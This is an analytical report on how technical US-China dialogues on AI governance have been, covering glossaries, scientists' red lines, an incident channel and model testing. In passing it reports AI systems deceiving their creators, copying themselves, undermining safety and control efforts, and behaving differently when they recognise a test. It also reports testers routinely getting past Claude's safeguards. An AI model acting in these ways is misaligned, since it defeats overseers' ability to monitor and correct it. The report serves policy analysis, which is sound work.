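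Brookings published the American list that August as *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), alongside the Chinese one from CISS. A year after the first discussion, the teams met in Munich again, where they proposed 20 more terms related to risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, told the webinar that the five recognised nuclear powers had needed ten years of difficult discussions to produce a joint glossary of nuclear terms. Parallel glossaries are much quicker to produce because neither side has to give way, and readers can see where the two sides disagree.

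For example, the American experts used the Pentagon's 2023 definition of "autonomous weapons systems", which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. Weapons that an operator can override also count.

The Chinese experts offered no equivalent definition. They relied on a paper that their government had submitted to UN talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

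- It can kill.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions, scenario or target.
- It learns and expands its functions in ways that go beyond what humans predicted.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must remain under human control and allow people to intervene at any time.

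An armed drone that searches for radar sites by itself but that an operator can recall is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. On the Chinese list it is not unacceptable, because somebody can stop it. Without the recall link, it would be neither acceptable, because nobody could intervene, nor unacceptable, because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

The Chinese list, read literally, covers only weapons with all five characteristics, and few armed forces would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that they cannot stop. Beijing would therefore give up very little by offering to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. An American official who read the offer with the Pentagon's definition in mind might mistake it for a major concession.

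This is useful, but a careful analyst could have learned it without going to Munich by comparing the positions both governments had already published. The experts added more where no official definition existed. Li Qiang, a military law specialist in the Chinese glossary group, found no established definition of "loss of control" over AI in Chinese literature and proposed one in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

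The American experts defined loss of control as a situation in which humans "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for example because it can deceive them or copy itself. Li's broader definition also covers any system that does not operate according to the objectives humans intended, even if they could still switch it off. Drawing on a Chinese government framework, Li also listed the danger that terrorists could learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

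If a chatbot gave a terrorist useful instructions for making a toxin, but its developer could still shut it down, the incident would count as a loss of control under Li's entry but probably not under the American definition. If the two governments agreed to notify each other of "loss of control" incidents without settling this difference, one government might expect to be told about an incident that the other saw no reason to report.

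Li also suggested borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" of particular acts only if it directly ordered them. Under this stricter test, an AI agent that chooses its own steps would often be outside human control, because nobody ordered those particular steps. That seems too strict to be practical. The tests also serve to establish who is responsible for an act, not whether anyone could have prevented it. But Li's suggestion is specific enough to debate, and the American experts' glossary contained nothing like it.

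The Americans defined "catastrophic risk" numerically, as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, which has roughly 340 million people, a disaster that permanently harmed 60 million would not qualify unless it also met the second threshold. They defined "existential risk" by applying the same percentages to the whole world, so it includes disasters that most people would survive. Writers on the subject usually reserve the term for human extinction or something comparably final.

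These figures don't count as thresholds on the five-marker yardstick because reaching them doesn't require anyone to act, such as a company notifying a regulator or one government calling another.

### From definitions to proposals

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings divided a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis might start with a technical failure, such as a model error that engineers may or may not be able to identify, or a signal distorted by natural causes. It might also start when a government deliberately or accidentally uses AI to disrupt or destroy something.

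Governments cannot deal with all these causes at once, so Sisson suggested three ways to rank them. Governments could multiply each cause's probability by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which it could cause a crisis, or start with the technology closest to military use. Sun replied that nobody has enough data on real military AI failures to calculate the probabilities. He preferred to start with mature technology while watching for newer systems that might develop unexpectedly fast.

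Kahl's reply contained the most practical ideas. The two countries could:

- draw up a shared classification of AI failures and incidents
- exchange their principles and documentation for testing military AI, but not the code
- notify each other of exercises involving AI, such as those with drone swarms
- require a human to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, for example when aircraft intercept one another
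- agree on ways to confirm that a voice or text message on a crisis line is genuine and not synthetic

Several of these proposals would meet a marker if someone worked out the details. For example, Kahl did not name the offices that would exchange notifications or say how many drones an exercise must involve to trigger one.

He did explain why verification is difficult. The same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI can look identical to one that does not. Inspectors would need extensive access to tell the difference, and each government would worry that the inspectors were spying or looking for weaknesses. This may be why no unofficial dialogue on AI has published a verification procedure, and a more diligent group of experts could face the same problem.

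Sisson deliberately kept her model fairly abstract. She argued that much of the existing discussion is either too general to derive principles from or so technical that it is "impenetrable to decisionmakers". If she is right, a dialogue could score five out of five and still be of little use to a minister. But the officials who carry out an agreement need more detail than the minister who approves it, and an organiser could write for both.

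### What happened in the room

Anyone can check the glossaries and joint publication from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but outsiders have to rely on the participants' accounts for almost everything else.

Meserole told the webinar that each team wrote memos before the early rounds, and that those on how AI systems fail were among the most valuable. A military that believes its rival doesn't understand these failures may expect the rival to deploy unsafe systems, and feel pressure to rush its own. The teams weakened that argument for rushing by writing down what they knew. This is a plausible example of technical detail being useful, but Meserole did not say which failures the memos covered.

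Schneider said the teams moved from simple hypothetical cases to war games. In some games Americans and Chinese played on the same team, and she wrote the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident. Each side also proposed its own scenarios, and the differences showed what each side considered most dangerous. Lu Chuanying said that nearly everyone in these discussions kept returning to the need for human control.

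The public evidence is thinner for the latest rounds. In Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In Munich in February 2026, more than 40 participants discussed risk tiers again, along with loss of control and the effects of AI on nuclear and biological security (CISS, 2026). These are technical subjects, and a published framework with clear boundaries between its tiers might well meet the threshold marker, but CISS's announcements do not specify the boundaries.

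The participants may also know less about military practice than their subject suggests. When a journalist asked at the webinar how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI differed, Schneider first answered "crickets". She said that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either military, and that the United States had published policies on the subject while participants were still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

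CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, have also run a similar dialogue with European experts, which met four times in 2024 and 2025. CISS's summary, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes two scenarios. In one, a military AI system misidentifies a civilian ship, and the countries involved have no standard way to communicate about it. The other concerns who is accountable when an AI-enabled weapon has unintended effects in a war zone. The participants recommended exchanging information about incidents and vulnerabilities, but the summary doesn't compare definitions or include any figures, tests or contact points, so it scores zero. The American dialogue had the same Chinese host and subject and also used scenarios. It held more meetings, but it scores higher mainly because of its glossary.

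### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have had the most technical expertise of the unofficial dialogues, though expertise alone does not make a dialogue technical. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton signed several of the later statements, as did researchers or executives from companies including Anthropic, ByteDance and Zhipu AI. A few signatories held posts in public bodies, including the director of Singapore's AI safety institute, who signed the statements from Beijing and Venice.

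The series scores zero because its main public output is a set of consensus statements addressed to governments. The statements' most specific proposals have become more concrete over time, but none includes a test a regulator could apply.

The signatories met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023 and called for coordinated research and governance to stop uncontrolled AI development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity". They first tried to draw red lines in Beijing the following March. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they proposed prohibiting the development of systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". They also wanted to prohibit systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

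Developers can see from these red lines what to worry about, but a regulator would still have to decide what counts as crossing them. A model that writes better training code for its successor might count as improving itself, or the rule might apply only if a model changes its own parameters without permission. One lie in a laboratory test might count as deceiving a model's creators, or the regulator might require a pattern. Almost any capable programming model can help somebody conduct a cyberattack, so a ban would need to specify how much help to prohibit.

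In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed a "Safety Assurance Framework" under which developers would have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. A regulator could then stop a model without having to show that it is dangerous. An international body could later set standards for checking that countries enforce the framework. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, suggests penalties such as "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards".

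The Venice proposal comes closer to verification than anything else in the series, because it specifies who must prove what and the possible consequences of failing to do so. It does not explain how a developer could prove that a system will never deceive anyone. The scientists seem to have been aware of this gap, and they also asked for more research on verification. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) emphasises independent audits.

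By the time the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, developers seemed to have crossed at least one of the red lines set in Beijing. The signatories wrote that some existing AI systems showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. This suggests that developers had already built systems that could deceive their creators. But nobody had agreed on a test for deception or appointed anyone to apply it, so crossing the line had no consequences. The scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also recommended mandatory safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release.

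The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). It was about attacks that people carry out with AI. The signatories warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with minimal technical capacity would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at evaluating them. This forecast is easier to check than a red line because it has a date, but the vague word "certain" would make it hard to prove wrong.

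It may be unfair to judge IDAIS by the lack of test methods in its statement. Such statements are meant to show politicians that leading Chinese and Western scientists share the same worries, and some scientists would probably not have signed one with a long appendix on testing. The scientists also spent the first day of the Beijing meeting discussing research agendas and possible regulation, possibly in far more detail than the statement does. Still, IDAIS shows that a dialogue with excellent engineers and computer scientists will not necessarily produce technical documents.

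### The digital economy dialogue

The October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy scored only one point, for comparing what Americans and Chinese mean by "safety" and "security". It also produced six recommendations on AI, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published in full.

The firmest proposal is that the two countries should agree on norms for using advanced AI, such as not conducting cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. It is fairly clear what would break such a promise, but proving who broke it would be much harder, and the participants did not suggest how. They also wanted the two countries to support global AI summits, invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks, and do joint research on AI in less sensitive fields such as healthcare. Their proposed dialogue on loss of control would consist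 of leading laboratories and safety experts, and would be protected from "bilateral pressures".

Their best technical idea was to aim for interoperable evaluation methods, which they thought were a more realistic goal for the near future than uniform standards. A uniform standard would require both countries to run the same test, while interoperable methods would let each keep its own tests as long as the other could interpret the results. If a Chinese laboratory reported that its model could not help a user make a pathogen, for example, American evaluators would want to know how hard the task was, how many attempts the model had, and whether it could search the internet. A list of such items that both sides agreed on would have been a good start on a test method.

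The participants were more specific about trade. They proposed separating civilian from military uses when governments restrict exports, and creating a joint technical mechanism to clarify the criteria for export licences and how companies are removed from control lists. They also judged that heat, energy, cooling and materials now limit growth in computing capacity more than the chip manufacturing process does. This is unsurprising, given the chip specialists in the Chinese delegation. The participants suggested moving AI into a separate dialogue on commercial uses, the interoperability of models, and good practice on safety.

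### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is partly unofficial and partly official. Singapore hosted a 2025 conference where more than 100 experts from 11 countries set priorities for AI safety research, as described in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published on the OECD's AI policy site. A second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), appeared on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute.

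Its subjects are more technical than those of the IDAIS statements, with separate sections on evaluating systems, assessing the risk of loss of control, and building secure infrastructure for evaluations. But it is an agenda for researchers. A ministry could use it to decide which tests to fund, but it does not contain the tests themselves.

The section on verification is also easy to misread, because it concerns whether an AI system works as its designers specified. In a negotiation, verification means checking whether a country or company has kept its word. The two can overlap, since nobody can check a promise to release only safe models without some way to tell whether a model is safe.

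A government convened the Singapore Consensus, so counting it as a Track 2 dialogue would be misleading. If anything, it supports the view that governments can hold technical discussions if they invite scientists and ask them a narrow enough question.

### Dialogues that outsiders know mainly from participants

The strongest description of technical work comes from Jack Shanahan and another former senior US official, who remained anonymous. They described the series to DefenseScoop before leaving for its May 2024 meeting in Thailand, which was held at about the same time as the first official American-Chinese talks on AI in Geneva.

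The group began with definitions. The Americans took some time to realise that their Chinese counterparts understood lethal autonomous weapons differently, and Shanahan said both sides grasped the differences only when they "put things down in print". Where an American said "system", a Chinese participant might use a term that translates as "platform". The group also worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons before moving on to testing.

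According to the anonymous official, the Chinese side initially preferred to discuss broad principles. The organisers responded with role-playing exercises about two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one exercise, an error in a weapon's algorithm causes it to hit the other country's aircraft and kill the pilot. The country responsible says it was an accident, and nobody believes it. Participants concluded that a government could make such a claim credible only if it had done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency beforehand. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who realised that principles would not be enough.

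The group then had to decide what such standards would contain. One session on acceptable error rates went badly. A Chinese participant proposed a 75% safety level, and when the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether an accident would mean "one dead American". The official thought the participant might have been joking.

The group made more progress on what should happen after an accident. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its military equipment, so the group was drafting standards for an investigation that the other side could trust without taking part. The standards would define what counts as an incident, from a death to the loss of a tank or ship. They would also have to assure the other country that investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed. No other unofficial dialogue on AI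 is known to have come as close to a verification procedure.

The American participants intended to finalise the testing standards in Thailand. If the finished text is as detailed as they suggested, the series would deserve a point for definitions, another for test methods and possibly a third for verification. But neither of them quoted any of it to DefenseScoop. A score of three out of five rather than zero would therefore rely on the accounts of two people, one of them anonymous, who had good reason to present their work favourably. The story about the error rate makes them more credible, since people who only wanted to advertise the dialogue would probably have left it out.

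The anonymous official also said that the group got into detail "maybe better than any other bilateral or multilateral dialogue", and called this "our comparative advantage". That comparison is hard for any participant to make, because the other dialogues are private too.

Even less evidence is available about the meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Samm Sacks found them substantive, but she gave NPR no example of a definition, figure or test from the discussions. NPR also reported that the two governments' different concerns affect these unofficial talks and lower expectations of concrete results. American officials worry about cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, while the Chinese government is more concerned with the stability of its political system and making its own hardware. If participants share their governments' priorities, they may find it hard to design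 a test together because they would want to test for different things.

At another unofficial dialogue in Beijing, organised by the Grandview Institute and the British mediation group Inter Mediate, participants discussed how AI affects nuclear security. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supported the event, reported that they generally agreed the two countries should keep talking and might involve the other recognised nuclear powers.

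Including serving officials did not make the public record more detailed. On 25 August 2026, the Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department hosted the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing, which about 40 people attended. Participants explored cooperation on AI, political trust, trade, science and technology, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026). Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department, listed agriculture, tourism and law enforcement among the areas in which the two countries should expand exchanges, but did not list AI. With this many subjects to cover in one day, participants are unlikely to have discussed in much depth how to test an AI model.

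That October, specialists were still proposing test methods as a subject for future exchanges. At a public Brookings panel reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested that the two countries discuss how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI and compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how developers could build test environments that would contain such models.

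## How technical have official talks between two governments been?

Based on public information, official talks between the United States and China score zero out of five at every step from May 2024 to November 2026. They came closest to a marker in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The channel would count as a working arrangement if the published accounts specified which offices will use it and when.

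Each government usually describes a meeting separately. Comparing the two accounts shows what both sides were willing to acknowledge, which is often very little.

| Step | American account | Chinese account | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The sides compared approaches to AI safety, and Washington raised Chinese "misuse" of AI | AI poses risks, and Beijing objected to American restrictions | 0 |
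| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the governments | 0 |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | A proposed "notification mechanism" for AI incidents | A discussion of issues "relating to AI" | 0 |
| Washington, 25–26 September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents | 0 |
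| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | An agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions | A call by Xi to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control | 0 |

The Shenzhen score is the least certain because it is based on brief accounts from the days around the meeting. A fuller text could raise the score.

### Geneva and the second round

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compared the summaries the two governments issued the next day. The White House reported that the sides had "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management". Beijing called the talks in-depth, professional and constructive. Both acknowledged that AI brings risks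 as well as benefits.

Beyond that, each government mostly reported its own complaint, and neither complaint had much to do with how to test a model. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but their spokesperson did not say what kind of misuse. The Chinese took a "stern stance" on American restrictions, probably the export controls on advanced chips.

The governments also disagreed about where rules should come from. China wanted the United Nations at the centre. The United States spoke of building "global consensus" and seemed wary of words like "rules" and "standards", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The wording matters because a test method that two countries share is a kind of standard.

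The meeting produced no joint statement or specific project, and Geopolitechs described it as more about "setting up the table" than reaching results. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest, which seems to overstate them.

Commentators disagree about whether the participants had the expertise for a more technical discussion. MacCarthy and Schonander say that American technical experts met Chinese political officials, and that this mismatch made the talks drift towards politics and trade. The Asia Society briefing instead blames a lack of technical expertise on both sides. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who led the American team, both worked on technology policy. They might seem like technical experts compared with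 diplomats from the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, but someone who tests models for a living might consider them generalists. The Chinese side also included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator in supporting roles, so it was not purely political.

Better-matched delegations would probably have helped, but less than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest. Chip controls were among Beijing's main grievances, and a Chinese engineer would also have raised them if instructed to.

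That August, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi in Beijing. They agreed to arrange a second round on AI, according to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The release gave no date or agenda. In November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but no second round on AI followed. More than two years after the Geneva talks, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) still described them as the last official AI dialogue between the two countries.

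The Asia Society briefing argues that the channel did not survive the change of American president mainly because generalists had staffed it. The argument has some merit, since the American AI Safety Institute, which employed people who could test models, survived the same transition under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But a domestic institute is much easier to keep than a dialogue with a rival, and the new administration was not eager to resume talks with Beijing about AI.

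### From Beijing to an incident channel

The two governments again gave different accounts of what came out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol for best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Five days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced anything by then. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while the two countries were competing.

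A protocol normally contains procedures, while a dialogue may only be a series of meetings. By the end of the summer, the governments had not yet held any such meetings.

Before the first session, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Exchanging definitions would have earned a point, and it would have been useful because a government cannot promise to test frontier models before release without deciding which models those are. ThePrint reported that Washington also worried that a future Chinese model might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, and that it wanted to raise allegations that Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation, which means training one model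 on another's answers. The two sides could have a technical discussion about the hacking risk, but China was more likely to deny the copying allegations.

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only that they had discussed AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the meeting four days later as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. None of these accounts defines a frontier model.

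The leaders then met in Washington, and late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the fact sheet announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The Chinese announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), matches it on both points. The two sides' accounts agree more closely here than anywhere else in the official record, which suggests that they had agreed on at least these two sentences in advance.

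The two governments had apparently not settled what to call the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost everything, whereas the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Under the researchers' definition, a channel for "SI incidents" might go unused for years. The administration clearly did not intend that, but the new term still needs a definition.

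### What the incident channel lacks

The accounts of the agreement do not specify who would answer a call. Bessent negotiated the channel, so the Treasury is one candidate. CAISI knows much more about models but has no power to make decisions about them. If the incident involved hacking, the National Security Agency, the cyber defence agency CISA and the White House cyber office could each claim the job. In Beijing, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and two security ministries have overlapping responsibilities. If a Chinese official sent the Treasury a warning on a Saturday night about a model that seemed able to help design a pathogen, a duty officer would have to find someone who understood it, and Beijing could not tell whether that had happened.

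The trigger for a notification is just as unclear. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough, or what a notification would contain. In September, Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security. The White House wrote of "SI incidents" and Xinhua of "AI-related incidents", a term that could in principle include a fault in a hospital booking system. By November, Bessent was speaking of "serious incidents", which at least implies some minimum severity.

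In that November speech, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he described each nation as alerting the other to incidents involving its own models. The outlet was summarising the Treasury's text, so the exact wording may matter less than it appears to. If that is the rule, it would be awkward to apply to most leading Chinese models, which are open-source, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's knowledge. If criminals in a third country used one to attack American banks, Beijing would be responsible for the alert, but Washington would find out first. A sensible rule would let whichever government discovers the problem report it, no matter who built the model.

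The governments would also need to settle what follows an alert. The country that receives it might have to acknowledge it within an hour or be free to ignore it, and might be able to ask questions. Most importantly, there would have to be limits on how it could use the information. Suppose a Chinese model discovers a flaw in software that banks in both countries use, and Beijing reports it. American intelligence could use that flaw to break into Chinese systems before anyone repaired it. If Beijing expects this, it will repair its own systems before calling, and the alert will lose much of its value.

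None of this requires a breakthrough in computer science. Two officials could write a first version on a page. It would list an office on each side, the hours it operates, a few categories of incident, a deadline for replying and a promise about use. The difficulty is that each line gives one agency a job that another may want, or restricts what an intelligence service can do.

The two governments may not have got far with the channel by October. A week after the White House announced it, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still wrote that Washington was going to propose it. This isn't strong evidence, because the interview with Bessent behind the article may have taken place before the summit. But on 10 November Bessent himself said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, not that it was already operating.

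### Bessent on testing models before release

Bessent gave that speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. A year earlier, the committee's digital economy dialogue had urged the two governments to begin talks on testing. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share the methods that worked best for assessing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

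This is the most technical aim in the official record so far. It puts one of the five markers on the agenda but doesn't earn a point, because he described no test.

MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended much the same thing in July. They wanted specialists from government agencies to meet regularly and share how they test models, without asking for anything in return. Each country would improve its tests out of self-interest. Because neither side promises anything, such an exchange doesn't need verification and is less likely to collapse when one side suspects the other of cheating. But it would not restrain a government that prefers to release a dangerous model.

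It is unclear how much the Americans could share. According to the Asia Society briefing, a June 2026 executive order set up a process for assessing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and a benchmark determines which systems count as "covered frontier models". The benchmark is classified because publishing it could reveal what the government knows about attacking and defending computer networks.

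So the United States is developing the kind of threshold that would earn a point on the yardstick, but keeping it secret, even from its own public. A low score for the official talks may therefore reflect secrecy rather than a lack of detailed tests. Officials may have better tests than any unofficial group but be unable to discuss them.

Some practices would still be safe to share because they reveal nothing about any particular American system. For example, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that evaluators should test a model both with and without its safeguards, because a model that refuses a request may still be capable of fulfilling it. They could not safely share a list of the hacking tasks in the classified benchmark, which would reveal a great deal.

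The Asia Society briefing suggests that nuclear, biological and radiological misuse may be the easiest topic to start with, since neither the United States nor China wants third parties to gain such knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. It also worked with the company on filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are receiving the method through an industry forum. The Chinese government's AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse and includes a system for grading risks. Officials could compare what each side's grades mean without revealing how well any model performed. Hacking would be much harder to discuss because the US government accuses China's government of it.

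### Shenzhen

In the weeks before Xi and Trump's next meeting, the United States and China were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They also had trade, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan to discuss, and interpreters take up part of any such meeting. That left only a few minutes for AI, which was too little time to discuss test methods.

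Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

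In the same interview, however, Bessent described the agreement as covering "major military actions", and then as a rule that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. The agreement's scope determines which weapons it would restrict. Some warships, for example, have guns that can automatically detect and shoot down an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. An agreement covering every military decision would require a human to take part in each shot, making these guns almost useless, while one covering only major operations would not affect them or most of the autonomous weapons that worry people.

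The word "involved" is no clearer. A commander who switches on a system in the morning is, in some sense, involved in what it does that afternoon. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had spent years comparing what their countries meant by human control and still ended up with definitions that would permit different weapons. Bessent, speaking on television, offered no definition, though a written text may be worded more carefully.

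Xi's statement is also broader than Bessent's, because it concerns AI in general and not only its military uses. Each man may have emphasised what his own government cared about most. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the APEC leaders' meeting that day. Both statements are compatible with his remarks, because a president can oppose global rules and still accept an understanding with one rival.

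These accounts show that the leaders discussed human control and that Bessent considered the result an agreement, but not whether the dialogue due by November took place or whether specialists exchanged anything about testing.

### Who leads the delegations

In 2024, foreign policy and national security officials led the talks. In 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng, who already ran the two countries' trade negotiations, took over the AI talks as well.

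This has advantages. Bessent is close to Trump, and He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo, so each can get a decision from his president more easily than the officials who went to Geneva could. They also meet often, which gives a subject a much better chance of being discussed in detail. The New York session was part of the eighth round of their economic talks, while the Geneva channel never reached a second round.

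But the Treasury has not usually had a large role in AI policy. According to the Asia Society briefing, Bessent's small staff is likely to be stretched, and China's commerce and foreign ministries probably lack the authority to direct the security, industrial and military bodies whose cooperation an agreement would need.

Trade officials may also turn the exchange of best practices into a bargain. If an American evaluator has a useful test, a negotiator may wonder what Beijing would offer for it. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep export controls out of the AI talks for a similar reason, but that is hard when the same two men handle both subjects. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent discussed the chip restrictions in the same interview as the military agreement.

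Talks led by finance officials can still be specific. International rules on how much capital banks must hold specify percentages because central bankers and bank supervisors worked them out. Bessent and He could likewise set the agenda and leave the technical work to specialists.

The two governments would first have to choose the specialists. CAISI is the obvious choice on the American side because it has arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. China has no exact equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions that doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do. According to the Asia Society briefing, American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even when both attended the same international meetings. If so, the two governments'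 best experts may barely know one another.

### What two allies managed in 2024

Talks between American and British officials were much more technical. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum for their new AI safety institutes to work together on testing advanced models. The institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both companies had given the institutes access to the models before release.

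The institutes ran separate but complementary tests and published the results together. They examined what each model could do in biology, hacking and software development, and compared it with earlier models. Their staff asked the models questions and gave them longer tasks to carry out with software tools. In one test, the American institute tested o1 on 40 publicly available hacking exercises. It solved 18 (45%), while the best of the other models solved 14 (35%). The 18 included three cryptography exercises that no other model in the comparison had solved.

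The institutes also tested whether users could get around Claude's safeguards. The American team reported that testers routinely did, and that the model then gave answers it should have refused to give. The institutes cautioned that their results were preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

This earns a point for test methods, since anyone could obtain the 40 exercises and give them to another model. It earns none for thresholds, because no score required anyone to delay a release. The models were weak by later standards, and the results are of little use for understanding the systems of 2026. But the results do show that officials from two governments can agree on what to test, run the tests and publish a result that embarrasses a company.

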